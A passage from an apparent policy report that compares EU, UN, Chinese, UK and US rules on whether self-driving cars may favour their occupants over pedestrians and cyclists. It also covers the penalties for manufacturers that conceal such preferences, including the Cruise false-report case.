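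The ban on causing a collision could help occupants. In the three-trajectory example, a car that swerves hits either a barrier or a cyclist who was safe. If it brakes straight ahead, it hits the pedestrian, but that collision began when the pedestrian entered its lane. A cautious manufacturer might therefore program the car to brake straight ahead, which is also safest for the occupant. The manufacturer could be sincerely trying to follow the rule rather than favouring its customers.

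None of the accompanying material covers priority between occupants and people outside the vehicle. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the main contents of the draft, from safety management to monitoring after sale, and ethics is not among them. The proposals for official guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) don't mention the issue, and neither does the working group's list of topics for the coming years. One proposal could help indirectly, because it would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during testing and, if the ADS played a part, show what it has changed. An investigator who asked why the planner had rejected the other trajectories might then discover an occupant preference.

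The UN rules could also weaken the EU rule if the EU accepts approval under Regulation 185 in place of its own approval. Vehicles could then enter the EU market without meeting point 2.1.1.2, unless the European Commission keeps that point as an additional condition. The Commission's 2026 amendment already brought several definitions closer to the UN framework.

In July 2025, China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for developing driving automation, but these advise developers and are not a condition of sale. A mandatory standard, GB 44721, followed on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a human ready to take over, and that it will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a Chinese official had told the UN working party in January that the national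 rules built on the UN draft and added more detail. If a person fails to take over, the vehicle must minimise safety risks and try to stop at the roadside. This requirement, like the UN wording, leaves open how the vehicle should divide a risk that it can't remove.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding, but it sets a general standard and leaves the details to ministers. They must publish a statement of safety principles, designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The Act has no rule on choosing between occupants and outsiders. Its standard has the same weakness as the "model drivers" in the Mercedes-Benz guideline, because people disagree about whether a careful and competent driver would save herself. Ministers could settle this in the statement without a new Act, for example by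 copying the EU's ban and extending it to ordinary driving.

American federal policy addressed ethics in 2016 and dropped it a year later. The 2016 policy, from NHTSA, asked developers for a voluntary safety assessment covering 15 areas, including ethical considerations. NHTSA wanted developers to resolve conflicts between goals such as safety and mobility openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The assessment would only have asked companies to explain their choices. The guidance that replaced it in 2017 took what NHTSA called a "nonregulatory approach" and listed 12 safety elements, such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness, but not ethics.

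American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no official examines the software before sale as a European authority does. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A limit on how heavily the software weighs occupants' safety could meet that requirement if it came with a fixed test, but a general duty not to put occupants' safety ahead of outsiders' probably could not. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

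### Penalties for concealment

A manufacturer can break the EU's ban without meaning to, because point 2.1.1.2 doesn't mention intention. A network that learned from human drivers to favour occupants would violate the ban as much as one that engineers had biased on purpose. But penalties for concealment generally depend on what the company said and knew.

In the EU these penalties come from the general law on type approval, Regulation 2018/858, which lawmakers adopted after the Volkswagen scandal. It requires member states to punish manufacturers that make false declarations, falsify test results or withhold data that could lead to a recall or the loss of an approval. The Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. The fine for a full year's small series of 1,500 vehicles could reach €45 million. A company that told inspectors its planner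 was impartial, while knowing that it used an occupant weight of 3, would risk both kinds of penalty.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company responsible for an automated vehicle to give false safety information or withhold safety information that it has to provide. Senior managers can also be liable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. The Act's ban on lying about an occupant preference is therefore clearer than any ban on the preference itself.

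The position in the United States is similar, as one case shows. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and in 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. California had already suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The case shows that a company operating deployed cars has hidden safety information from a regulator, although the information did not concern favouring occupants. The fines were small for a firm owned by a major carmaker.

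In the United States, lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison, and deliberately misleading NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone carries up to 15. But a company that is never asked how much weight its software gives to occupants' safety can keep quiet without making a false statement. NHTSA could still order a recall if it decided that favouring occupants was a safety defect, but it would first have to detect the preference and explain why a car that is safer than a human driver is defective.

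Laws against misleading advertising don't fit the problem well either. They mainly protect customers, and a car that secretly favours its occupants gives customers more protection than they were promised. A buyer who wanted an impartial car could complain of deception, but the pedestrian who bears the extra risk isn't a customer.

Victims can sue for damages, which may be the best way to obtain a company's internal files. The EU's product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. A company that withheld simulation reports showing that its cars favoured their occupants could therefore be presumed to have sold a defective product. The victim's family would still have to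 show that the defect caused the death. They could do so if the car had visibly swerved into a cyclist, but probably not if it had only driven ten centimetres closer to her.
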